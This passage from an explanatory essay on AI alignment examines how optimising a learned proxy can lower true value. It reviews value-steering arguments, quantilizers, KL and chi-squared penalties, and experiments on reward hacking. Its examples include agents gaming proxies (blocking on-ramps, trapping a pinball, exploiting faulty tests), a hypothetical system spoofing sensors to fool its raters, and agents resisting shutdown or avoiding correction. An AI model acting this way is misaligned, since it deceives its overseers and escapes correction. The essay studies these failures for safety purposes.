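The gain may be tiny. If the starting policies differ in true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and η is also 0.1, true value initially rises by 0.001 for each unit of k, on a scale from −1 to 1. That satisfies the theorem but is probably too little for anyone who wants useful work from the system. The result shows that weak optimisation can bring some benefit, but not that it is enough.

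The proof also doesn't show that a given proxy has a safe and useful level of pressure. At the junction with a uniform starting distribution, for example, any pressure lowered true value. Marklund and colleagues chose a proxy whose errors are independent of true value and cancel out on average, but a developer has to work with whatever errors training produced. The guarantee is also an average over possible environments and preferences, so even the proxy in the proof can do harm in a particular case.

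Even if a good level of optimisation exists, the theorem provides no way to find it, because the calculation requires the true reward. Neth discusses the obvious alternative of optimising until things start getting worse and then stopping. People would only need to tell whether true value was rising or falling, not measure it exactly. But the harm may appear only after a delay, or in something nobody measures. An unrelated event such as a natural disaster could also make things worse while the optimisation was still helping. And the method works only if the system lets people switch it off.

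## Can a strong agent use a learned value without searching for its errors?

Most of these theorems describe a system that scores every outcome and looks for the highest-scoring one. The more capable such a system is, the harder it optimises its target and the more of the target's errors it finds. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent that values something does not work this way. If he is right, a very capable agent could have imperfect values and still be safe, because it would use its intelligence to achieve what it values rather than to find whatever its values rate highest.

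### Values that steer planning

Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions. If a student values doing well at school, this influences her, in many situations, towards plans likely to lead to learning and good grades. Another student may care slightly more about learning and forget a quiz because he was reading a physics book. Neither has the "correct" value, and both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

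His main example is a liking for candy. He pictures it as a few thousand small rules built up over a lifetime of experience. One rule makes a hungry person plan to get candy when it is available, and another makes their mouth water when they hear the word. Someone would still value candy if they lost the mouth-watering rule, or if all their rules changed a little in strength. But if every rule referred to flowers instead, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The concept therefore has to be roughly right, but two people with somewhat different concepts of candy can both value it.

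The person doesn't treat any rule in this collection as a score to raise. Turner really does care about candy, but he suspects that a search for whatever most strongly activated his own candy rules would find something that involved no candy. In his account, values "steer optimization" and are not its target, so they don't have to withstand it.

He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son, "value-child", cares about working hard. The other, "evaluation-child", cares about choosing plans his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but the mother is attracted to the gym teacher, which slightly inflates her rating of any plan that involves him. As evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. With superhuman intelligence, he might find a string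 of meaningless symbols that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million. Value-child has no reason to look for such a string, because writing it is not working hard.

Eli Tyre's reading project fits this account well. He maximised pages per day and drifted towards lighter books. He had presumably valued reading in the ordinary way before the project, and the drift came from making page count his goal.

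Turner adds that an agent that seeks high ratings would exploit its judge even if the task were simple, such as making diamonds or playing noughts and crosses. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design, not from the complexity of human values. He accepts that the optimiser's curse will lead value-child into some mistakes, but he thinks their size depends on the search. If he is in a bad mood while comparing three research projects, he may miss the best one, but he does not expect the mistake to be fatal.

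Whether a missing influence is harmless also depends on whether the others compete with it for resources. Suppose 100 influences each govern a separate decision worth one unit. If one disappears, even unlimited optimisation of the rest secures 99 units and leaves the last decision to chance. But if the decisions share a budget, optimising the rest takes resources from whatever the missing influence protected. This happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where the neglected attribute falls to its minimum. Losing the mouth-watering rule is harmless partly because a dry mouth doesn't serve any of the person's other influences.

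### Planning is still a search

Turner sketched in code how an agent that values diamonds might plan. The agent starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from a generative model, predicts their consequences, and adopts the first change that scores as an improvement under its diamond value, then repeats the process. One critic objected that this looks like an ordinary search for highly rated plans, which Turner had warned against.

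Turner later clarified that an agent may use ratings as long as a high rating is not its main or only aim. He might think of five things to do with his brother and choose the one that sounds the most fun, without making his own judgement of fun his purpose in life. The motives differ, but that doesn't determine how hard the planning optimises for high ratings.

An agent that considers only a few options at a time can still apply a great deal of optimisation pressure. Suppose a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and one answer to each choice earns a point under the agent's value. The agent starts with a plan that scores zero, repeatedly tries changing one choice at random, and keeps each change that raises the score. It reaches the highest-scoring plan after about 120 attempts. Drawing complete plans at random would produce that plan about once in a billion draws, so the agent has applied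 20.8 nats of pressure relative to random plans.

This kind of search reaches an error only if the steps towards it also look like improvements. It would therefore usually miss an isolated spike like the one Cross and colleagues constructed, which is a point in Turner's favour. But it would readily find an error with a gradual slope leading up to it, like the gym teacher's effect on the mother's ratings.

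The same critic's other objection concerned how the agent got its values. He imagined a third child, "almost-value-child", who values challenging work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without tricking anyone. Similarly, developers who try to teach an agent to value diamonds may accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or for thinking that it is making pretty, transparent rocks. An agent that values pretty, transparent rocks might later fill the universe with clear quartz. These cases involve wrong influences, whereas most of Turner's examples involve missing or weakened ones, so Turner's examples show less about errors in training than they seem to.

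Turner replied to a similar point that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. That is true, but a search can find differences without aiming at them. In the model S = V + E, hard selection on S favours options with a large error E whatever the agent's motive. Another critic observed that the conflict is still there but hidden. If the agent's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer may see an exploit where the agent sees an excellent new way to make diamonds.

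Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent with the wrong values would be disastrous. His argument shows that an agent need not deliberately search for errors to exploit in its own values, and that an imperfect value need not lead to disaster. But it does not show that an approximately learned human concept is close enough to avoid disaster. That still depends on the kind of error and on how far the agent's plans depart from familiar cases.

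### The face argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives one reason to expect the errors in a learned value to be small. She disputes Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, which rests on examples of a mind that lacks one whole component, such as boredom. Human faces are fragile in that sense too, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But a network trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leaves out the nose. Leaving out a whole component is a mistake people make when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or an adult lists human values and forgets boredom.

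As evidence, Grace shows eight unselected faces from a website that generates them. All eight look ordinary, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks an AI system that learned her values as accurately as networks learn faces might well carry them out better than she does. She also points out that people's values differ, so there must be a range of acceptable values rather than a single correct set. She finds it hard to describe values that would survive a lot of training on human examples and still be disastrous.

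Her critics replied that producing a typical face is a different task from judging the images that a search turns up. The network behind the website is a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image like those in its training data. Setting all the numbers to zero, roughly the centre of what it has learned, still produces a normal face. An evaluator instead takes any image and scores how much it looks like a face. A generator can be excellent even if it would score strange images unreliably, because it almost never produces them.

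Searching for inputs that an evaluator scores highly gives very different results. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled with high confidence. Unlike the altered photograph of an apple, these images did not have to resemble any real object. This is why one of Grace's critics said that the image with the highest face score is not a face. A planner that chooses the future that scores highest on human value would be using its concept of value as an evaluator, so the quality of generated faces is weak evidence that the chosen future would be good.

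A generator and a classifier can also work together. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes a search for images that strongly activate particular neurons in a classifier, including the neurons that represent its categories. The researchers used a generator to supply the images instead of adjusting pixels freely, so the search favoured natural-looking images, which people found easy to interpret. Search against a classifier can therefore give sensible results if something else keeps the candidates realistic, although a recognisable image can still be wrong in ways that a viewer would miss.

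One defender of Grace's argument expects AI planners to combine a generative model that proposes realistic courses of events with an evaluator that guides it towards good ones. He argued that a dangerous failure would then be more like a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy child than an image of a grotesque non-face, because an unrealistic plan would fail. He thought developers could prevent this by improving the evaluator along with the generator.

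That describes the danger better. The evaluator no longer has to reject nonsense, but it still has the harder job of separating realistic good futures from realistic bad ones. Turner doubts that improving both parts together would be enough. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the judge works and is trying to get a high rating.

A critic of the defender's proposal also argued that a generator keeps results realistic by keeping them typical of its training data. This does little harm when the goal is a face, because faces are common in photographs. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would rarely produce a good face, however strongly a classifier guided it. If the best futures differ from the past as much as faces differ from other images, a planner limited to typical futures would not find them.

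Faces are also unusually easy to check, because people can tell at a glance whether an image looks like one. They can't always tell whether a plan has worked. If an AI system takes over the sensors in a building, the readings may look perfect while someone is robbing its vault. People who rate only what they see would give that outcome the top rating, and a system could learn to predict their ratings very accurately without learning what they wanted.

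Mistakes in the real world can also do far more harm. One critic guessed that about one or two in a million generated faces would look very unrealistic, which would be an excellent error rate for a website. But an agent that made 1,000 important decisions a day with an error rate of one in a million would make a serious mistake about every three years, and a million copies of it would make 1,000 serious mistakes a day.

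### Judging outcomes, judging actions and imitating people

A developer can reduce an agent's search for errors in a learned value by basing the objective on actions rather than outcomes. An objective based on outcomes rewards any route to a high-scoring result, including routes nobody has thought of. The developer can instead score each step by whether it is appropriate, or train the agent to imitate what a person would do in the same situation. Marklund and colleagues proved their information bound only for objectives that depend on outcomes.

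Grace describes a system that follows an enormous number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Designers could choose the rules so that the system reliably tidies a house. But it would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to tidy it, because it doesn't choose its movements by their effect on tidiness. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". They make a goal more likely to be achieved without maximising anything, and she thinks there may be a large range of them.

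Grace also expects some commercial demand for restraint. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If strong maximisers tend to do damage when their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose something weaker. But she notes that buyers will accept more risk than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

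Judging actions does not stop an agent from searching for errors if it looks for the action that will get the highest rating. Suppose a supervisor rates each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The agent then cannot raise the rating by tampering with the result, but it can still choose a proposal because the supervisor will find it persuasive. Turner therefore groups agents that aim for human approval with evaluation-child, even if the approval is for actions.

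An agent that imitates people does not choose its actions to raise a rating. It may work faster and more cheaply than people do, but it will repeat their mistakes and miss plans that would not occur to them. Imitation also does not guarantee mild behaviour, because a person might decide to build a powerful maximiser, and a faithful imitator might do the same.

These limits matter more for harder tasks. Grace's critics accepted that a system could drive a car between two places without inventing anything. But a system that reliably achieves a goal humanity has never achieved must, almost by definition, find a new method, and many new methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This is a strong objection to relying on rule-followers for everything, but a weaker one to using them for the many jobs that people already know how to do. Of the four claims, rules and imitation make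 the claim about restraint more plausible and the claim about sufficiency less plausible.

### Reflection and further learning

Turner also argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool it. An agent that values diamonds might consider searching every possible plan for the one it rates highest. If it understands its own weaknesses, it will predict that the top-rated plan would exploit them and yield few diamonds. It therefore rejects the search because it values diamonds, even though the search would have corrupted that same value. Turner compares this to a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violent. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house, so his values needn't be good in every situation.

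It seems plausible that a strong agent can use a learned value without searching for errors that it would itself regard as errors. One critic described a case where the boundary is unclear, in which an agent with a fleet of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale even a tiny saving is worth a lot, so the agent studies exactly how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It isn't trying to deceive itself, but its search for savings keeps testing the limits of its concept. If those limits differ slightly from the human ones, reflection will not reveal the difference, because an agent that values transparent rocks will protect that value as carefully as another agent would protect a value for diamonds.

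Reflection might also turn a loose set of influences on an agent into something closer to a single objective. An agent whose preferences conflict can end up worse off by its own standards, for instance if it pays to swap one thing for another and then pays to swap back. It therefore has some reason to make its preferences consistent, and a fully consistent agent would behave as if it were maximising a score. Grace accepts that there is pressure towards consistency but questions how strong it is and what it would lead to.

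In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, regards bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, so the repair has achieved nothing. Grace suspects that useful repairs are more common than useless ones like this, but says she does not know. Her rule-following house tidier would be under no pressure to make such repairs unless some of its rules led it to examine and change itself.

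Further training is a more direct threat to the steering picture. A 2025 analysis of agents that keep learning distinguishes between a process that updates the agent's beliefs and one that updates its desires. The second process steadily moves the agent's desires toward whatever its reward function actually rewards, including the mistakes. On this account, an agent might start out like value-child and become more like evaluation-child the longer it trains. Developers could stop updating its desires early, but the agent would then have to apply fixed desires to situations that training never covered.

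An agent might also protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as people do when they avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. An agent with good values could likewise avoid rewards that would corrupt them. But an agent with slightly wrong values could avoid correction the same way, so this strategy helps only if the values were good enough when the agent became able to protect them.

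### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

Turner and his critics mostly rely on thought experiments, and a language model's ordinary behaviour is consistent with either view. A model that gives honest answers may value honesty, or it may have learned that its scorers reward honest answers. A reader of the 2025 analysis pointed out that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing and later training. This ability is good evidence that a model can apply a concept to new cases, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a high score required something else. The analysis's author replied that present language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn so much by imitating people, but he expected reinforcement learning to have more influence over time and imitation less.

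An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by giving an agent a task whose scorer has a known flaw, then varying how long the agent may plan without changing its training. If the agent values the intended result, extra planning should improve its work without making it exploit the flaw more often, and telling it about the flaw should make accidental exploitation rarer. If it values the score instead, extra planning and knowledge of the flaw should both make exploitation more common.

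Even that experiment could mislead in either direction. A coding agent that has come to value passing tests might exploit a faulty test without caring about its score, much as almost-value-child takes harder courses without caring about his mother's ratings. An agent that does want a high score might not exploit the flaw if it suspects that the researchers planted it.

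## How can optimisation be limited on purpose, and what does it cost?

A developer who cannot tell what an agent values can still limit how hard it searches. Soft optimisation, or mild optimisation, is any method that deliberately stops short of the highest proxy score. These methods differ in what they guarantee, what a developer must know to use them, and how much useful work is lost.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

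Because a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, it makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let h(x) be the harm that option x does, which is never negative. With Q as the base distribution and P as the quantilizer's, it follows that

expected harm = Σ P(x) · h(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x)/q) · h(x) = (1/q) · (expected harm under the base distribution).

If a random action from the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, an action from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. The developer only needs to know that disastrous actions are rare in the base distribution, not which actions they are.

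Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher proxy score under the same guarantee. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the one action whose probability rose by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends only on that factor. Under a cap on that factor, the system scores highest by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions as much as the cap allows and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

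The guarantee covers only one choice, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a person who has taken the earlier steps has a 10% chance of taking the next. The person then has a one in 10 billion chance of completing the plan. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 will take every step if each ranks in the top tenth, which makes the plan 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans limits that increase to a factor of ten, but the agent has to rank whole plans, including its responses to events that have not happened yet.

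Difficult tasks weaken the guarantee even for a single choice. If the base distribution solves a task once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. The guarantee then limits expected harm only to a million times that of the base distribution, so if the base distribution causes disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer could cause it every time.

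Choosing a larger q does not improve the worst-case ratio of disasters to successes. Let s be the base distribution's chance of success and h its chance of disaster. For any q above s, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q and causes disaster with probability at most h/q, so the worst case is h/s disasters per success. Letting the base model act 1/s times would also produce one success and h/s disasters on average. The quantilizer's actual harm may be much lower, because harmful actions need not score well.

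*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion by considering a quantilizer built from a language model. The developer asks the model to write as a good person trying to accomplish some task, draws many answers, and keeps one of the best. A single draw is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person helps with the chemistry but makes the base distribution riskier, because the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier, or a deceptive AI system posing as a biologist. Such characters rarely appear in ordinary answers, but a quantilizer with a small q selects from rare answers.

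One reader replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that do not start from human behaviour, rather than safer than its own base model. That seems right, and it means the quality of the base distribution matters more than the choice of q.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation, about a million draws per answer when q is one in a million. Developers could try to train a model to behave like a quantilizer directly, perhaps on filtered samples, but a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train one is an open problem.

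### When imitating or maximising is better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats an action's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and their hidden part is no worse than −k on average, because a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will usually still meet it when demonstrating the task. Carey then asks which strategy guarantees the highest true value.

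To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the proxy scores of human actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q. If the hidden part can be very bad but never good, a quantilizer guarantees a true value of

100 − 50q − 1/q.

The guarantee is highest, at 86, when q is about 14%. Imitating people guarantees only 49. Maximising the proxy guarantees nothing, because an action that people almost never take could do any amount of hidden harm without affecting the average.

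The ranking changes if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −20. Maximising now guarantees 80, while the same quantilizer guarantees 73. Carey proves that in such cases the best guarantee always comes from one of the two extremes, maximising or imitating.

If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Enormous harms and enormous benefits might cancel out in the human average, and even a slight change in their proportions could upset the balance. This is a serious problem for quantilizing actions with large long-term effects, although the worst case requires a rather hostile world.

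Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, and the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

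The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human attempts with the highest proxy scores. They beat the maximising agents on true value in every task. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. This result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests and does not match the theory, which provides a guarantee only for pinball. Small samples may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

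### Setting the limit from the accuracy of the proxy

Carey's best q depends on k, which a developer may not know. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed setting q by measuring how well the system's learned values predict human judgements on cases held back from training.

A simpler version of the idea goes back to Taylor. If the proxy's error, in either direction, has an average size of ε across the base distribution, quantilizing can raise that average to at most ε/q. The guaranteed true value is therefore the average score of the selected options minus ε/q. With scores again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best q is √(ε/50). An average error of 1 gives a q of 14% and a guarantee of 86, as before, while an average error of 0.01 gives a q of 1.4% and a guarantee of 98.6. Because ε averages the sizes of the errors, overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel out, so the guarantee holds even when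 single errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions.

In Gillen's version, the agent has a probability distribution over the possible true value of each plan. The held-out cases give a limit on how badly this distribution misjudges ordinary plans. Selection can loosen that limit by a factor of up to 1/q. The agent considers every value function that still fits the loosened limit and chooses the mixture of plans with the best worst-case value. The result is often a quantilizer, but it can also leave out the highest-scoring plans if their value estimates are too uncertain. At the railway junction, such an agent would avoid the crash if it was unsure how good a crash was, but not if it was wrongly confident that a crash was good.

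Gillen showed this only in toy examples with an invented value distribution and an invented limit on its error. Establishing a real limit takes a lot of checking. Suppose people check n random cases and find the proxy exactly right every time. At 95% confidence, up to 3/n of cases could still contain an error of 100 points, so ε could be as high as 300/n and the best q is √(6/n). That q is about 8% after a thousand clean checks and about 0.25% after a million, and getting it down to one in a million would take six trillion.

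These figures also hold only if the system chooses from the distribution that people checked. Gillen concedes that developers would be tempted to bypass the limit, because it makes the system less capable. One reader added that relaxing the limit slightly would probably do little damage each time, so developers might notice the threshold only after crossing it.

### Stated targets and risk aversion

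An aspiration-based agent aims for a stated level of success rather than maximising a score. If asked for an expected output of 100 paperclips, it might choose at random between two plans, with a two-thirds chance of picking one that makes 80 and a one-third chance of picking one that makes 140. Many mixtures of plans would meet the same target, and the agent's designers want explicit safety criteria, such as avoiding drastic changes to the world, to decide among them, whereas a quantilizer leaves the choice to chance.

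The junction example shows why the criteria are necessary. The agent scores a crash at 1.0, the straight run at 0.9 and the worst safe outcome at 0.4. With a target of 0.9, it can choose the straight run every time. A target of 0.85 also permits a 75% chance of a crash and a 25% chance of the worst safe outcome. A target of 0.95 requires at least a 50% chance of a crash, because no safe outcome scores above 0.9. The developer therefore has to know roughly how much success is possible by acceptable means. The safety criteria are also proxies, and an agent that searches hard for the plan that best satisfies them may exploit their errors.

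One critic objected that the main danger is conflict, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still fight people who would otherwise shut it down. A modest target does not remove the motive to fight, though the right safety criteria might.

The discussion at Forethought was about a different approach, making AI systems averse to risk. Such a system still maximises expected utility, but each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it chooses a certain 100 units over a gamble on 10,000 unless the gamble has more than a 10% chance of success. A risk-neutral system would gamble at anything above 1%. Risk aversion could discourage an agent from a risky attempt to seize power, but not from exploiting an error in its target when success is nearly certain.

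### KL penalties and early stopping

In reinforcement learning, the usual form of restraint is a penalty on KL divergence from the base model, to which the best response is the Boltzmann optimiser. In the standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out, the quantity

reward − β · log(P(x)/Q(x))

is the same for every output at the optimum, because otherwise the system could gain by shifting probability from outputs where it is lower to outputs where it is higher. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

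A KL penalty therefore trains a model towards a range of outputs, not the single output with the highest score. Some other methods pick the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to what people do. Carey points out that these methods can cause unlimited losses, because all the hidden harm might lie in the one action they choose.

If the reward is bounded, a KL penalty offers a guarantee like the quantilizer's, but the guarantee is very sensitive to the penalty's weight, β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. Halving β raises the limit to about 485 million.

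Cohen and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune. When they trained their chat agent with a fixed penalty per token, the penalty stopped restraining it once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything, so they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget.

Early stopping limits how long a model is trained. Developers save copies of the model during training, ask people to judge outputs from each, and release the copy whose outputs people like best. These judgements have to be independent of the proxy, because the proxy score usually keeps rising after the outputs start getting worse.

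The best moment to stop is hard to spot because quality changes slowly around the turning point. Suppose training gradually raises the optimising power k at the junction, and the probability of a crash starts at 1%. Between k = 9 and k = 12, average true value falls by less than 0.01, while the probability of a crash rises from 6% to 8.4%. People would need to rate about 8,000 outputs from each copy to have a good chance of detecting the fall in the average, but only about 900 to detect the rise in crashes. Developers who know what a disaster looks like should therefore count disasters as well as average the ratings. Neither method will reveal a disaster too rare to appear among the rated outputs.

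### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) connects the strength of the penalty to the quality of the proxy. In the paper, a proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes targets that were unrelated to people's wishes from the start, and it allows a good proxy to be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches.

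In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is high average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. But an agent trained on speed alone made its cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck on the ramps never arrived.

Their theorem measures distance from the base policy by chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² under the base distribution. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

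gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so any further gain in the proxy must come from true reward.

For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of options, χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed and their correlation with true reward, r, is 0.9, keeping the top 20% guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.59 standard deviations. Keeping the top 10% guarantees 0.50, and by the top 4% the guarantee has almost vanished. If r is 0.99, the guarantee lasts until about the top 0.2%. Stricter selection may still increase true reward, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

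Penalising chi-squared (χ²) divergence also stops a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in the proxy while keeping its KL divergence small. In the earlier power-law example, switching to rarer and higher scores cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but it would raise the χ² divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a second change, which is to compare how often two policies visit each state as well as how they act there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the base policy when compared action by action, but over time it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

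The table gives median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows. For the chat model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and the distinction between actions and visited states does not apply.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
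| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not trained |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy, while optimising it with the new penalty did better. The new penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was large for insulin but tiny for the chat model, where it was smaller than the variation between runs. A language model that takes many steps with tools is more like the insulin task than one that writes a single chat reply, so states may matter more for it.

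The results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure true reward could not choose the strength that way. The theorem suggests a setting based on r, but estimating r also requires some measurements of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimated χ² with another trained network, whose errors a stronger agent might learn to exploit.

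### Staying close to an imitator

Even a strict penalty restrains a system only as well as its base model represents trustworthy behaviour. Cohen and colleagues explain why more training data might not stop an imitator from assigning some probability to acts people would never commit.

Their theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that correctly predicts what the demonstrators do, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts actions that earn close to the maximum reward. All the data come from before the event, so both programs fit them equally well. The learner must therefore keep giving the second program some probability, which depends on how many extra bits that program needs.

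If the twin needs 30 extra bits, its share is about a billionth of the original program's. An agent with a budget of about 21 nats can then wait for the event and switch to the twin's behaviour. The switch uses the budget only once, so the agent can follow that behaviour from then on, even if no demonstrator would ever have acted that way. As data accumulate, the simplest unprecedented events occur and stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

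No real network is an ideal learner of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the full theorem. Their experiment with the silent teacher supports part of it, since the agent found a simple pattern that it could continue while using almost none of its budget. But the high reward for silence was not what made it simple, so the experiment did not test the claim that the best strategies for earning reward are usually simple. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, compared transcripts from the experiment and preferred the base model's teacher to the agent with a 10-nat budget in 85% of comparisons, and to the agent with a 20-nat budget in 89%.

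Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give one action probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, and give the only alternative 10%, 20% and 30%. The imitator takes the first action with a probability of 70%, takes the second with 10%, and asks a person for help with the remaining 20%.

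If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible explanations, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrators, and it will never do something they would never do. The chance that the imitator asks for help also falls towards zero over time. But nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could miss an important explanation.

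### Which tasks can a restrained system do?

Whether a quantilizer is useful enough to satisfy the sufficiency claim depends mainly on how often the base distribution already succeeds. The table assumes that the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a billion and that the quantilizer has to succeed almost every time.

| Base success rate | q needed | Largest possible chance of disaster |
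| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | no guarantee |

The first two rows of the table cover a lot of valuable work, such as summarising documents, answering customers or fixing routine software faults. People already do these jobs well on their good days, so a system that consistently works at that level is worth having. Developing a new drug or finding a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades probably belongs lower in the table, at least if the system has to succeed in one attempt. Confirming even a one-in-a-billion disaster rate would take about three billion trials without a disaster.

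Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest that limiting optimisation gives up much more improvement in some tasks than in others. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic policy task it achieved only 11%. The base policy may have been close to good behaviour in the first two tasks but far from it in the third. If so, staying close to the base policy in the pandemic task would have ruled out most of the possible gains.

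A developer can make a restrained system more useful by improving its base distribution. If better demonstrations raise the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten without making disasters more common, the quantilizer's guarantee becomes 100 times stricter. One reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested repeatedly retraining the base model on its own outputs so that their quality gradually improves. But this can weaken the guarantee because selection compounds across rounds. Five rounds of training on the top 10% can make an output 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

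Breaking a hard task into easier parts may help more if people can check each part before the system continues. An AI research assistant can propose an experiment, wait for approval, and then propose an analysis. Gillen had this kind of work in mind, with the assistant helping to solve alignment so that later systems would not need the same limits. The checks are needed because separate choices can add up to a plan that no person would have made, but they work only if people can recognise a bad step. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance moderately above human level, but below the best an unrestrained system could achieve.

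## What happens in experiments as pressure rises?

To limit optimisation well, a developer needs to know roughly where more pressure starts to do harm. Researchers have looked for that point by raising the pressure on a known proxy while measuring the true objective separately.

### The first fitted curves

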